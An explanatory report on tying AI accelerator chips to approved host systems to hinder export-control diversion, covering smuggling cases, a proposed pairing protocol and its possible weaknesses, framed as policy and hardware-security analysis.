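# Binding AI accelerators to their host systems to stop restricted chips from being moved

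## What is a host system, and how do restricted AI chips get moved?

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic behind artificial-intelligence models. Most accelerators in data centers are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the best-known come from the American company Nvidia. An accelerator needs power, cooling, an ordinary processor to feed it data and, for large models, fast links to other accelerators. The equipment around it is its *host*, which can mean a circuit board, a server, a rack or a whole cluster.

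*Binding* cryptographically ties an accelerator to its host system. The accelerator runs only in a host that the manufacturer, or perhaps a regulator, has approved for it, so it would be useless if someone moved it to an unapproved one. Interest in binding comes from export control. The United States restricts sales of the most powerful accelerators to China and a number of other countries, but smugglers have still carried them to China. Little has been published on binding AI chips, though makers of phones, servers, network switches and machine tools already sell products with similar locks.

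### From chip to cluster

The hardware nests, each level inside the next.

| Level | What it holds | What it takes to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip package | The processor silicon with stacks of memory beside it, in a flat block several centimetres across | A rework machine that melts the solder joints between the package and its board |
| Module or card | One package on a small circuit board, with the parts that regulate its power | A screwdriver and some care, since it plugs into connectors or a slot |
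| Baseboard | Typically eight modules and the switch chips that link them | Opening the server and lifting out a heavy board |
| Server | The baseboard, ordinary processors, storage, network cards, fans and power supplies | Unplugging the cables and sliding the chassis out of its rack |
| Rack | A cabinet of servers with shared power and sometimes shared liquid cooling | Disconnecting power, cooling and network, then rolling the cabinet away |
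| Cluster | Many racks on one fast network | Moving a good part of a data center |

A technician with ordinary tools can therefore unplug every component up to the rack except the chip package. Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, comes in two main forms. One is a card that fits an ordinary server's standard expansion slot (PCIe), much like a gaming card. The other is a module in Nvidia's SXM format, which fits only a matching baseboard. Photographs of the SXM module on TechPowerUp show power-regulation parts crowded around a 700-watt chip, and two connectors on the underside, one short and one long. The module is not soldered to the baseboard, so a technician can remove it quickly, whether for repair or for another purpose.

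The levels are less distinct in newer designs. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a rack in which 72 GPUs work as one unit. Each of its boards has two GPUs and a general-purpose processor, and two such boards share a tray, so the smallest piece a technician normally slides out of the rack holds four GPUs.

### Keys, signatures and fuses

Any lock between chip and host requires one piece of hardware to prove its identity to the other. Hardware usually does this with a *key pair* rather than a printed serial number, which anyone can copy. A key pair is two large numbers that a device or its manufacturer generates together. The device keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone. Working out the private key from the public one would take more computation than an attacker has.

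A device can use the private key to produce a *digital signature* *s* = Sign(private key, *m*) on a message *m*. Anyone can then check the signature by running Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which returns true or false. The check fails if a single bit of *m* changes, so a valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message.

A signature does not show when it was made, so an eavesdropper could record an old one and replay it later. To prevent this, the checker first sends a fresh random number, which the device must sign. This is called challenge and response, and the private key never leaves the device. The checker also needs to know that the public key belongs to a genuine accelerator, so the manufacturer signs each device's public key at the factory with a key of its own. This produces a certificate, which lets any checker who trusts the manufacturer's public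 key recognise the device as one the manufacturer has certified.

The private key must be stored where software cannot read it. Chip designers keep secret keys in a *root of trust*, a small protected circuit that starts before the rest of the chip and checks what runs after it. Other parts of the chip can request a signature from this circuit but cannot copy the key. The secret often begins as a pattern of *fuses*, memory elements that the manufacturer can write once and nobody can change back. Fuses can also store other permanent information, such as a fingerprint of the manufacturer's public key or a count of outdated software versions that the chip must no longer load.

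*Secure boot* uses these pieces each time the power comes on. Code fixed in the silicon loads the first layer of the chip's internal software (its firmware) and verifies the manufacturer's signature on it. The chip stops if the signature is bad; otherwise, that layer verifies the next one, and so on. This matters for binding because the rule "run only in an approved host" would most likely be in the firmware, and without secure boot the owner could load a version without it.

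*Attestation* lets a checker learn what software a device is running and decide what to do about it, whereas secure boot prevents unapproved software from running. The device's root of trust signs a statement identifying the device and the software it has loaded, together with a fresh random number from the checker. The checker may be a remote computer or another component in the same machine.

### Which chips the United States restricts

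The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. US authorities barred sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China in September 2022. BIS now sorts chips mainly by a score called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The A100 performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 624 × 8 = 4,992, just over the main restriction's threshold of 4,800. The H100 and H200 score about 15,800, and the newer B200 about 36,000. The controls also cover servers that contain such chips.

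Restricted chips can sometimes be exported legally. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, introduced case-by-case review for some exports to China and Macau. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which includes the H200 but not the B200. Applicants must certify, among other things, that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what they ship to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test samples. Applications to export faster chips still face a presumption of denial.

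A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it restored licence requirements for three groups of countries on the US control lists and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt in those five countries if the exporter reports the sale. Exporters also need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data center that rents out more than 12 million TPP of computing (roughly the output of 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country.

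In guidance of 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) explained that exports to a data center in a third country have needed a licence since November 2023 if the data center belongs to a company headquartered in China. A *governed chip* is one whose location or use is restricted by a law, licence or agreement. Such a chip may therefore be legal in Kuala Lumpur, or even in Shanghai, and become illegal when somebody moves it to a different user nearby.

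### Diversions of whole servers

*Diversion* is the unauthorised transfer of restricted chips to a barred user or country. The largest case to reach a court involves complete machines. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men linked to Supermicro, a Californian server maker: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, its co-founder; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor.

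The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes an alleged scheme in which a company in Southeast Asia posed as the customer. In 2024 and 2025, this company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers containing H100, H200 and B200 GPUs. Supermicro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them to Taiwan, and from there they went to the buyer. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of servers took this route between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

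The men allegedly filled a rented warehouse with thousands of non-working dummy servers for Supermicro's own compliance team to inspect in August 2025, and later used some of the same dummies for a Commerce Department inspection. Before the inspectors arrived, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and fixing them to the dummies and their boxes. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, prosecutors also allege that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and that he and others produced false leases to suggest that the buyer had room for so many machines.

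An inspector who reads a server's sticker confirms only the sticker's location. A dummy server has no accelerator and therefore no private key, so it could not have answered a cryptographic challenge if anyone had been able to switch it on and send one. This supports attestation but gives little support to binding, because the real servers had left for China intact, with their accelerators still in their original hosts.

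Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and was still denying the charges that month (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. The claims above about Liaw and Chang remain allegations, and Supermicro itself is not a defendant. In an updated indictment unsealed on 8 December, prosecutors alleged that a Chinese electronics executive had helped to divert servers on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company (Broadband Breakfast, *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China*, 2026).

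*Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes three men who allegedly used sham buyers in Thailand to order 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023. Of these, 600 held chips that needed a licence for export to China. A company's compliance checks stopped the sale, and a second attempt, for 500 servers, also fell through.

### Diversions of loose accelerators

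Operation Gatekeeper, which US authorities announced in December 2025, targeted GPU smuggling. Houston businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company had pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others used falsified shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors also charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. They allege that Gong's workers, in several US warehouses, replaced the Nvidia labels on GPUs with labels bearing the name of a nonexistent company, "SANDKYAN", and that the export papers described the goods as generic computer parts. Prosecutors do not specify whether the GPUs were slot cards or SXM modules, and the description fits either.

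A Florida case involved both complete systems and separate chips. According to Gerut, prosecutors allege that Hon Ning "Matthew" Ho and Cham "Tony" Li used a fake property company in Tampa as a front for shipping GPUs through Malaysia and Thailand. Prosecutors told the court that 400 A100s reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 separate H200s.

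The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* cites six unnamed people who said that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was using several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. They said smugglers sent servers to data centers in countries where the sale was lawful, dismantled them there and imported the parts into China. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for ai training*, the smugglers preferred servers with eight chips, which are easier to carry, and rebuilt them in China. Nvidia said it had no evidence of this. No court has tested the story, so it deserves less weight than the guilty pleas.

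Whole servers account for most of the value in the public record. The $510 million of servers that allegedly left in three weeks of the Supermicro case is more than three times the total in Hsu's plea. But a handful of prosecutions is a poor sample, because one server maker's insiders can move more hardware than dozens of small traders, and investigators may find a warehouse full of servers more easily than a suitcase of modules.

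### Repair shops and rebuilt cards in China

Nvidia told Gerut that it provides no service or support for diverted systems, so other firms repair smuggled accelerators when they break. About a dozen Chinese firms were repairing restricted Nvidia chips by July 2025, mostly H100s and A100s, according to a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). The work is legal in China. One firm in Shenzhen said that it repaired up to 500 AI chips a month, at 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) each, and its advertising showed a test room with space for 256 servers. A second firm said that it could repair 200 a month and charged about a tenth of the GPU's original price. Both firms spoke anonymously about their own business, so the figures are rough.

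People in the trade told Reuters that a GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair, and that some GPUs in China had been running around the clock for years. Repair shops diagnose faults in circuit boards and memory and replace broken parts, some of which presumably come from other accelerators or servers. Binding would prevent a shop from fixing a server with a module from another machine, so it could shorten the useful life of a diverted server even though it would not have stopped the server from crossing the border.

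A loose SXM module does not need its original baseboard either. Wccftech's *SXM-To-PCIe Adapter Board Will Let Users Convert NVIDIA’s Top H100 AI GPUs* describes an adapter, sold on a Chinese second-hand marketplace, that lets an H100 module run in the expansion slot of a standard motherboard. The module would presumably lose its fast links to neighbouring GPUs, which matter much more for training large models than for running small ones.

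Factories in China also move individual chips, not just whole modules, by desoldering them from their boards. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* describes a factory video in which robotic arms, pick-and-place machines and automated soldering equipment move GPU chips and memory from Nvidia's top gaming card to slimmer boards that fit server racks. An earlier wave used the previous model, the RTX 4090. Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards* reports that one factory manager told the *Financial Times* the factory had taken apart more than 4,000 gaming cards in one December, up from about 1,000 the month before. Gamers Nexus' documentary project *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* shows repair shops that build their own high-end cards from parts of defective Nvidia products.

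These reports are about gaming chips. An H100 package would be harder to move because it has built-in memory stacks and needs far more power, and the replacement board would have to be much more complex. Still, the equipment and skill to move soldered GPUs exist at factory scale, so designers of a binding system cannot assume that solder will keep a package on its original board. If the key that identifies the host is stored in another component on that board, a smuggler could try to move that component too.

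### Transplant and relocation

These cases mix two different events. A *transplant* takes an accelerator out of its host and installs it in another. A *relocation* moves it to another place, with or without its host. If prosecutors are right, the Supermicro servers went to China with their chips still in their original sockets, which is a relocation without a transplant. Transplants without relocation are routine in lawful data centers, where a technician may move a working module from a failed server to the one beside it.

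Smuggling loose accelerators does not always involve a transplant. Accelerators taken out of working servers need one before anyone can use them, but those a straw buyer bought new, as boxed cards, may never have had a host. A lock would affect these new cards only if the seller had already tied each one to a particular machine. Smuggling dismantled servers, as in the DeepSeek report, may not involve a transplant either. A smuggler who ships every part and puts the same parts back together has only relocated the server, whereas one who leaves the bulky chassis behind may also have transplanted the accelerators.

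Binding directly affects only transplants. The lock depends on the chip's host system, which stays the same when a whole server is moved across a border. Location verification is a separate measure that determines where the server is. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress, would require it.

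## How would a chip check that it is in its own host?

The nearest published proposal for binding AI chips takes up about one sentence of *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The paper suggests "component pairing" as a countermeasure to factories that convert consumer graphics cards for data centers. Parts would compare identifiers and would not work in new combinations. The paper gives no protocol, so the steps below are inferred from standard cryptography and from designs for related locks, and a manufacturer might well arrange them differently.

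Since serial numbers are easy to copy, the host would have to prove its identity with a private key.

### Enrolment and start-up

The chip and a root of trust in the host each have a key pair. A third key pair belongs to an authority, which could be the manufacturer or a regulator. The public keys are *C* (chip), *H* (host) and *A* (authority), and the matching private keys are *c*, *h* and *a*. The factory writes *A* permanently into the chip.

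Enrolment happens once, while the chip and host are together at the server maker. Each signs a random number from the authority to prove that it holds its private key. The authority then writes a pairing record *R* = (*C*, *H*, *v*), where *v* is a version number that starts at 1, and signs it: *t* = Sign(*a*, *R*). Nothing in the record is secret, so the host can keep it in ordinary storage.

Ideally each device generates its own key pair, as O'Gara and colleagues recommend, so that no copy of the private key exists outside it. Google already does something similar with Titan, a small security chip it designed for its data-center machines (McLellan 2018, *Google's Titan*). Each Titan generates an identity key during manufacture, and Google registers the key in a separate database so that it can later check that a server is its own.

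Each time the power comes on, the chip and host go through these steps:

| Step | Where | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chip to host | The chip sends a fresh random number *n* |
| 2 | Host to chip | The host sends *R*, *t* and a new signature *s* = Sign(*h*, (*n*, *R*)) |
| 3 | Inside the chip | The chip checks that Verify(*A*, *R*, *t*) is true, that *R* contains its own public key *C*, that *v* is not lower than its stored counter, and that Verify(*H*, (*n*, *R*), *s*) is true |
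| 4 | Inside the chip | If *v* is higher than the counter, the chip raises the counter to *v*. It then unlocks |

The random number prevents replays. Petrie (2025) uses 128-bit random numbers for a similar purpose in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. He calculates that even after 36 trillion approvals, the chance of a new number matching an old one would be about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>.

The record includes the chip's public key because otherwise one record could unlock any number of chips. Petrie's earlier design for licensing chips, described in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), has the same safeguard. Each licence names a device ID that the owner cannot easily change.

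The version number matters when a chip moves lawfully. The authority signs a new record with *v* = 2 that names the new host. Once the chip accepts it, the chip's counter makes the old record invalid; otherwise the chip would run in either host. The counter must keep its value through a power cut and never decrease. O'Gara and colleagues suggest counting rare events by burning fuses one at a time. Petrie estimates that 2,000 fuse bits would cover daily licences for five years. Pairings change far less often, so a few dozen would probably be enough. An attacker might cut the power in the middle of a write, so the chip should burn the fuse, read it back and only then unlock.

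The chip needs its own private key *c* at enrolment and when an outsider wants a signed statement that the chip is in its proper host. The start-up check does not use *c*.

### Repeated checks

A chip that checked only at start-up would keep running if its host's root of trust disappeared a minute later. Petrie's off-switch could be adapted to prevent this. Each of its security circuits holds a usage allowance that is zero at power-on, rises when a valid licence arrives and falls with every operation. The logic that the circuit controls stops when the allowance is zero. In a binding scheme, a valid answer from the host, rather than a licence, would top up the allowance.

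How often the chip can check depends on how fast the host can sign its replies. Many servers contain a trusted platform module (TPM), a standard security chip that stores keys and signs statements about the machine. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) reports that one TPM took about 0.55 seconds to produce a signed report on the machine's software and roughly 0.4 seconds to produce a plain signature. At that speed, a TPM could handle eight accelerators that each requested a plain signature once a minute, which would take 3.2 seconds of every minute, but it could not keep up if they each requested one every second. The chip and host could instead agree on a temporary shared key at start-up and use it for later checks, since authenticating a short message with a shared key takes microseconds.

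Frequent checks also multiply false alarms. A cluster of 10,000 chips that each check once a minute makes 14.4 million checks a day. If one check in a million fails for a harmless reason, such as a busy management processor, about 14 chips would stop each day. A single stopped chip can stall a training run that uses the whole cluster. The chip should therefore stop working only after several missed answers.

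### Forms of refusal

If the check fails, the simplest response is for the chip not to start. Secure boot already works this way when firmware has a bad signature. But a chip that does not start at all is hard to repair, because a technician cannot tell whether the pairing or the chip itself has failed. A practical design would keep enough of the chip running to report the error.

A chip that fails the check could also run slowly, with a cap on arithmetic or on transfers to its memory. This would allow diagnosis and let an innocent owner get some work done while waiting for a new record. But a smuggler could use the reduced speed too, and 10,000 transplanted chips at a tenth of their normal speed can do as much raw arithmetic as 1,000 at full speed.

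Another option is to shut off the high-speed links to other accelerators, which would hurt large training runs most. A model small enough to fit on one chip would run as before. O'Gara and colleagues discuss encrypting these links and giving the keys only to chips in an approved group. They warn that data could travel through the CPU instead, though more slowly.

Nvidia's recent hardware already has something close to this. Its *confidential computing* mode protects a customer's data from whoever operates the server. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), this mode encrypts the PCIe connection to the processor and the NVLink connections between GPUs, and the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. A GPU can therefore withhold a working connection until a cryptographic check passes, but the current check would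 not stop the chip from being moved to another host.

Some proposals would have a chip destroy itself when it detects tampering. That would be a poor response to a failed pairing, which could happen because a technician put a module in the wrong slot.

### Why the chip must do the checking

The chip itself has to check its host and block its own operation if the host is the wrong one. A smuggler who transplants a chip chooses the new host and controls all its software, so if the host did the checking, the smuggler could use one that skips the check. The chip is the only part that still comes from the original manufacturer.

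In today's accelerators, attestation mostly lets the host check the chip, rather than the chip check its host. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces how an H100 sets up confidential computing. Nvidia's driver, running on the host's processor, starts the exchange and the GPU responds. Software in a protected virtual machine on the host then checks the GPU's certificates and firmware to confirm that it is genuine, and if the checks pass, the user can mark the GPU as ready. The GPU gets no proof of which server it is in. A smuggler could also avoid these protections by running the H100 in its ordinary mode, which lacks them.

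This arrangement suits its purpose of protecting a cloud customer's data. In *SoK*, a 2026 survey of 51 designs for protected computing on accelerators, Wang, Huang and colleagues found that 42 relied on security features in the host's processor. But a chip moved to a smuggler's host would be relying on the smuggler's own processor.

In Petrie's off-switch, the chip issues a random number and verifies the reply, as it would need to do for binding. The reply comes from a distant authority that must keep renewing its approval. Binding would replace that authority with a part a few centimetres or metres away, so the chip could run for years without a network connection or further approval. The drawback is that nobody could withdraw approval later.

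AMD's server processors can reject a board, and some Cisco equipment rejects a replaced chip. A binding scheme could use both kinds of check. Only the chip's check would hinder a smuggler, though the host's check would help an operator spot counterfeit parts.

### A stored key or a fingerprint of the board

If the host's identity is a key stored in one security chip, a smuggler may be able to move that chip along with the accelerator. The accelerator could instead measure the board itself, because small manufacturing variations give each board slightly different electrical resistance, capacitance and signal delays. A circuit that turns such differences into an identity is called a *physical unclonable function* (PUF).

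The closest example, *InterPUF* (2026), works inside a chip package. It uses a physical trait of the interposer, the layer that joins several small chips (chiplets) in one package, to authenticate the connections before admitting any chiplets. In 1,000 trials, its authentication tokens differed in about half of their bits, as unrelated random strings would. But the tokens are the output of a hash function, which would produce this result for any two different inputs, so the trials are little evidence of how steady the underlying trait is.

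O'Gara and colleagues describe a larger version, in which the system derives a cryptographic key from manufacturing variations in an enclosure. Cutting the enclosure open changes its electrical properties, so the system can no longer derive the key. Individual accelerators also differ measurably. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses timing differences to identify individual GPUs, without special hardware. That would help a host to identify its chip, but not the chip to identify its host, which is what binding requires.

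Physical measurements are noisy, so the chip would have to accept a near match. Suppose a board yields 256 independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Readings from two different boards would differ in about 128 bits, with a standard deviation of 8. If heat and noise flip a tenth of the bits between two readings of the same board, those readings would differ in about 26 bits, with a standard deviation of about 5. A chip that accepted up to 64 differences would almost never reject its own board or accept another. Real boards would be harder to identify reliably, because neighbouring measurements are related and years of heat can shift them all together.

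With a fingerprint, the board contains no stored key to steal, and its identity is spread over a large object that nobody can desolder. But each chip would have to measure its own board at enrolment, and a routine repair could change the result. The smuggler also controls the wires through which the chip takes its measurements, and might imitate the expected response with another circuit. A designer could make imitation harder by having the chip measure many properties in an unpredictable order, preferably along the same paths that carry power or data.

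Designers would almost certainly start with a stored key, because it gives a clear yes or no, uses standard parts and does not drift with temperature. A fingerprint makes more sense as an addition. For example, it could protect the host's key so that the key works only while the host's security chip is on the original board.

### What current hardware already has

Most of the cryptography needed on the accelerator's side already exists. Gu and colleagues report that Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each GPU's fuses during manufacture, and that only the GPU's security processor can use it. When the GPU starts, it combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign attestation reports. Five certificates link that second key to Nvidia's root certificate. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes an exchange in which the GPU signs a report containing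 the verifier's random number, and the verifier asks an Nvidia service whether any of the certificates have been revoked. Binding would need much the same exchange with the roles reversed, so that the GPU verifies the host.

Some Nvidia systems also have an external root of trust, a Microchip controller that checks the GPU's first firmware before the GPU finishes starting. So a GPU's start-up can already depend on another part. But if that part is on the same removable module, it moves with the GPU, so the key that identifies the host would have to be on the host's side of the connector.

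The messages are also standardized, by the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), which lets one component in a computer request another's certificates, a signed answer to a challenge, and measurements of its firmware. The industry body DMTF maintains SPDM and published version 1.4 of its *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* in May 2025. SPDM has since become an international standard, ISO/IEC 25706:2026, which iTeh's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* describes as supporting mutual authentication, in which each side checks the other. A presentation at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2022) listed PCIe among the technologies that had adopted SPDM.

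Products may implement only part of the standard. Nvidia (2025) lists commands for its network devices that let a host request certificates, challenges and measurements, but the list of capabilities does not include mutual authentication. Wang and colleagues found that most of the accelerator designs they surveyed lacked some of the support needed for reliable attestation, even in the usual direction.

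Rezabek and colleagues have built a working system that does something similar to binding on the host's side. It runs on Intel servers in Google's cloud and lets a remote customer check that a protected virtual machine and a particular TPM are in the same physical machine. The system identifies each machine by its unique keys and hardware IDs, because two servers with identical software produce identical software measurements. However, the customer does the checking rather than a chip, and no chip stops working if the check fails.

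| Part of the protocol | What exists | What someone would have to build |
|---|---|---|
| Chip's key pair | Identity keys in the fuses of Nvidia's data-center GPUs | Little |
| Host's key pair | TPMs and similar security chips in servers | A way to keep the key from leaving the host |
| Messages | SPDM, with optional mutual authentication | Firmware that makes the accelerator challenge its host |
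| Pairing record | Certificates for individual devices | A certificate that names both devices, and an authority to issue it |
| Version counter | Counters that block outdated firmware | A separate counter for pairings |
| Refusal | Secure boot and session keys that a GPU can withhold | A rule that ties them to the host's answer |

Much of the remaining work is writing firmware, which the manufacturer would have to do because secure boot rejects firmware from anyone else. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers firmware changes much faster to deploy than new silicon but easier to defeat with physical attacks. It estimates that changing all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that it would take a further 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips no longer mattered for the most advanced AI development. These estimates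 are for a more ambitious system than binding. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) places enforcement built into hardware among the least mature of 20 mechanisms for governing AI chips.

### If someone copies the host's key

The protocol assumes that only the real host can use *h*. Anyone who extracted that key could build imitation hosts anywhere, and these would pass the check on every chip whose record names *H*, which in a typical server is eight chips. Each host therefore needs its own key. If a manufacturer put the same key in every board of a model, one stolen key would work for the chips bound to all of those boards.

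Someone with physical access to the machine may be able to extract such keys. Rezabek and colleagues cite researchers who did this with attestation keys from Intel processors, and demonstrations of physical attacks with equipment costing less than $1,000. Intel and AMD do not promise protection against these attacks. They designed their products mainly for cloud data centers, where the person with physical access is supposed to be trustworthy, so the keys would be at much greater risk in a smuggler's hands.

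Designers can protect the key with a security chip that resists probing, or with an enclosure that erases the key when someone opens it. Rezabek and colleagues suggest a public register in which verifiers could spot duplicate keys, but it would do little against smuggled chips that never contact a verifier. Revoking a stolen key would have the same weakness, because an isolated chip would never receive the revocation notice.

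A smuggler who takes the host's security chip along with its eight accelerators does not need to copy anything. Building the key into a large or expensive component would help, as would requiring answers from several companion chips (quorum binding). The authority's key *a* needs even better protection, because a thief could use it to sign a valid record for any chip and any host. For his own scheme, Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each use of such a key, and using different keys for different batches of chips.

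### If the real host answers from far away

A smuggler could also leave the original host intact and forward the chip's challenges to it. Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur stays switched on without its accelerators, which are now in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away. Each random number is relayed to Kuala Lumpur, where the real host signs it and sends the signature back. Every signature is genuine, so all the checks in the protocol pass.

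The chip could time the reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so an unexplained delay of Δ milliseconds leaves room for a host up to

*d* = 200 × Δ / 2 = 100 × Δ kilometres away.

One millisecond of unexplained delay therefore allows 100 km. A microsecond allows 100 metres, and ten nanoseconds allow one metre.

A slow signature can hide a network delay of far more than a millisecond. The hardware TPM that Rezabek and colleagues tested took about 400 milliseconds to sign, and its timing fluctuated. If the chip allowed for a variation of 10%, or 40 milliseconds, the real host could be 4,000 km away. A signal would take 25 milliseconds to travel from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur and back over a straight fibre. Real cables are longer, but the 40 milliseconds leaves room for that. A faster signer would reduce the possible distance,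 but its timing would have to be predictable to within nanoseconds to show that the host is in the same rack.

*Distance-bounding* protocols deal with this by separating the timing from the signature. The chip and host first agree on secret values. The chip then sends a series of single bits, and a simple circuit in the host answers each one almost instantly. The host signs a record of the exchange afterwards. A relay could answer in time only by guessing, and in a well-designed protocol with 32 rounds, its chance of guessing every bit would be about one in four billion. These protocols require a fast circuit at both ends and a direct connection between them, which an ordinary TPM does not have. The chip also needs its own clock, because a smuggler who could slow the clock could make a distant host seem close. Titan generates its clocks on the chip for a similar reason.

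It might also help if the host's hardware encrypted all traffic to the accelerator and never revealed the key. A smuggler would then have to relay the accelerator's data as well as the occasional challenge, so the delay and the cost of the connection would grow with the amount of work. Current systems keep these keys in software on the host, so they would have to change.

Rezabek and colleagues defend against relays with a TPM key that works only if the machine has started approved software, which would not forward a stranger's requests. They prove that this is secure against an attacker who controls the other software but cannot tamper with the hardware. The proof does not cover a smuggler, who can tamper with the hardware at both ends of the relay.

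Even if a relay works, someone must keep the original host powered and connected for as long as the transplanted chips run, and the chips stop if the connection fails. For a cluster of thousands of chips, that means keeping hundreds of partly empty servers running abroad, which an inspector might notice.

### If someone disables the check

All these precautions are useless if the chip unlocks without a valid answer. The worst case is a firmware flaw that anyone can exploit with software, because one discovery could unlock every chip of that model with little extra effort. The manufacturer could publish a fix, but a smuggler would not install it. Independent review before sale therefore matters more than it does for products whose owners want updates.

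Physical attacks usually require work on each chip. Some disturb a circuit during the check so that it gives the wrong result, and others alter the circuit permanently. Petrie and Aarne warn that secure boot does not fully resist the first kind. Manufacturers can vary the timing of the check, repeat it in separate circuits and add sensors that detect disturbances.

Petrie's off-switch would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling some logic that the chip needs to calculate correctly. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. Nobody has published a test of a working chip with this design.

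The design would need some changes for binding. If each of the 10,000 blocks sent its own random number to a TPM that takes 0.4 seconds per signature, start-up would take more than an hour. The host could instead combine all the numbers into one hash, have the TPM sign it, and send each block a short proof that its number was included. Petrie's design hard-wires the authority's public key into every block. That would still work, but each block would also have to check the pairing record to learn which host to accept.

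The strength of the check needed depends on the attacker. Petrie designs mainly against a secret project with about a billion dollars that wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips, and treats a determined state as a harder case. Ansari argues that hardware for AI governance should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because no chip can be completely tamper-proof. That standard suits a treaty with inspections, but it does little for binding, since no inspector is likely to examine a smuggled chip. Binding depends instead on how much skilled work it takes to unlock each chip. If unlocking took only a few hours at a bench, the repair shops in Shenzhen that already handle hundreds of AI chips a month could add it to their services.

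## Should a chip be tied to a board, a server, a rack or a cluster?

The start-up check works the same way whether the host's private key is in a circuit board, a server, a rack or a computer that serves a whole cluster. The published proposals do not compare these options, so the comparison below is an inference from how the hardware fits together.

| Host | What a thief must take along | Maintenance that breaks the tie | Where the secret could be | Healthy chips that stop if the secret fails |
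|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseboard | The baseboard, or its security chip | Moving a module to another baseboard, or replacing the baseboard | A security chip soldered to the baseboard | Typically 8 |
| Server | The server, or its security module | Moving a module to another server, or replacing the part with the secret | A TPM or a management module | Typically 8 |
| Rack | The part with the secret | Moving a tray to another rack, or replacing the part with the secret | A switch tray, a management controller or power equipment | 72 in an NVL72 |
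| Cluster | The key server | Moving a machine to another cluster, or replacing the key server | A dedicated security server | Thousands |

### The part that holds the secret

Tying a chip to a larger host does not automatically protect it better, because a thief has to take only the chip and the part that holds the host's secret. Many servers could keep that secret in a Datacenter Secure Control Module, a standard plug-in part for server management and security. Petrie and Aarne point out that operators can replace this module without replacing the motherboard, and can use the same design with different motherboards. If the module held the secret, a technician could replace a broken motherboard and plug the old module into the new one without pairing the chips again, but a smuggler could also use the old module with a new motherboard.

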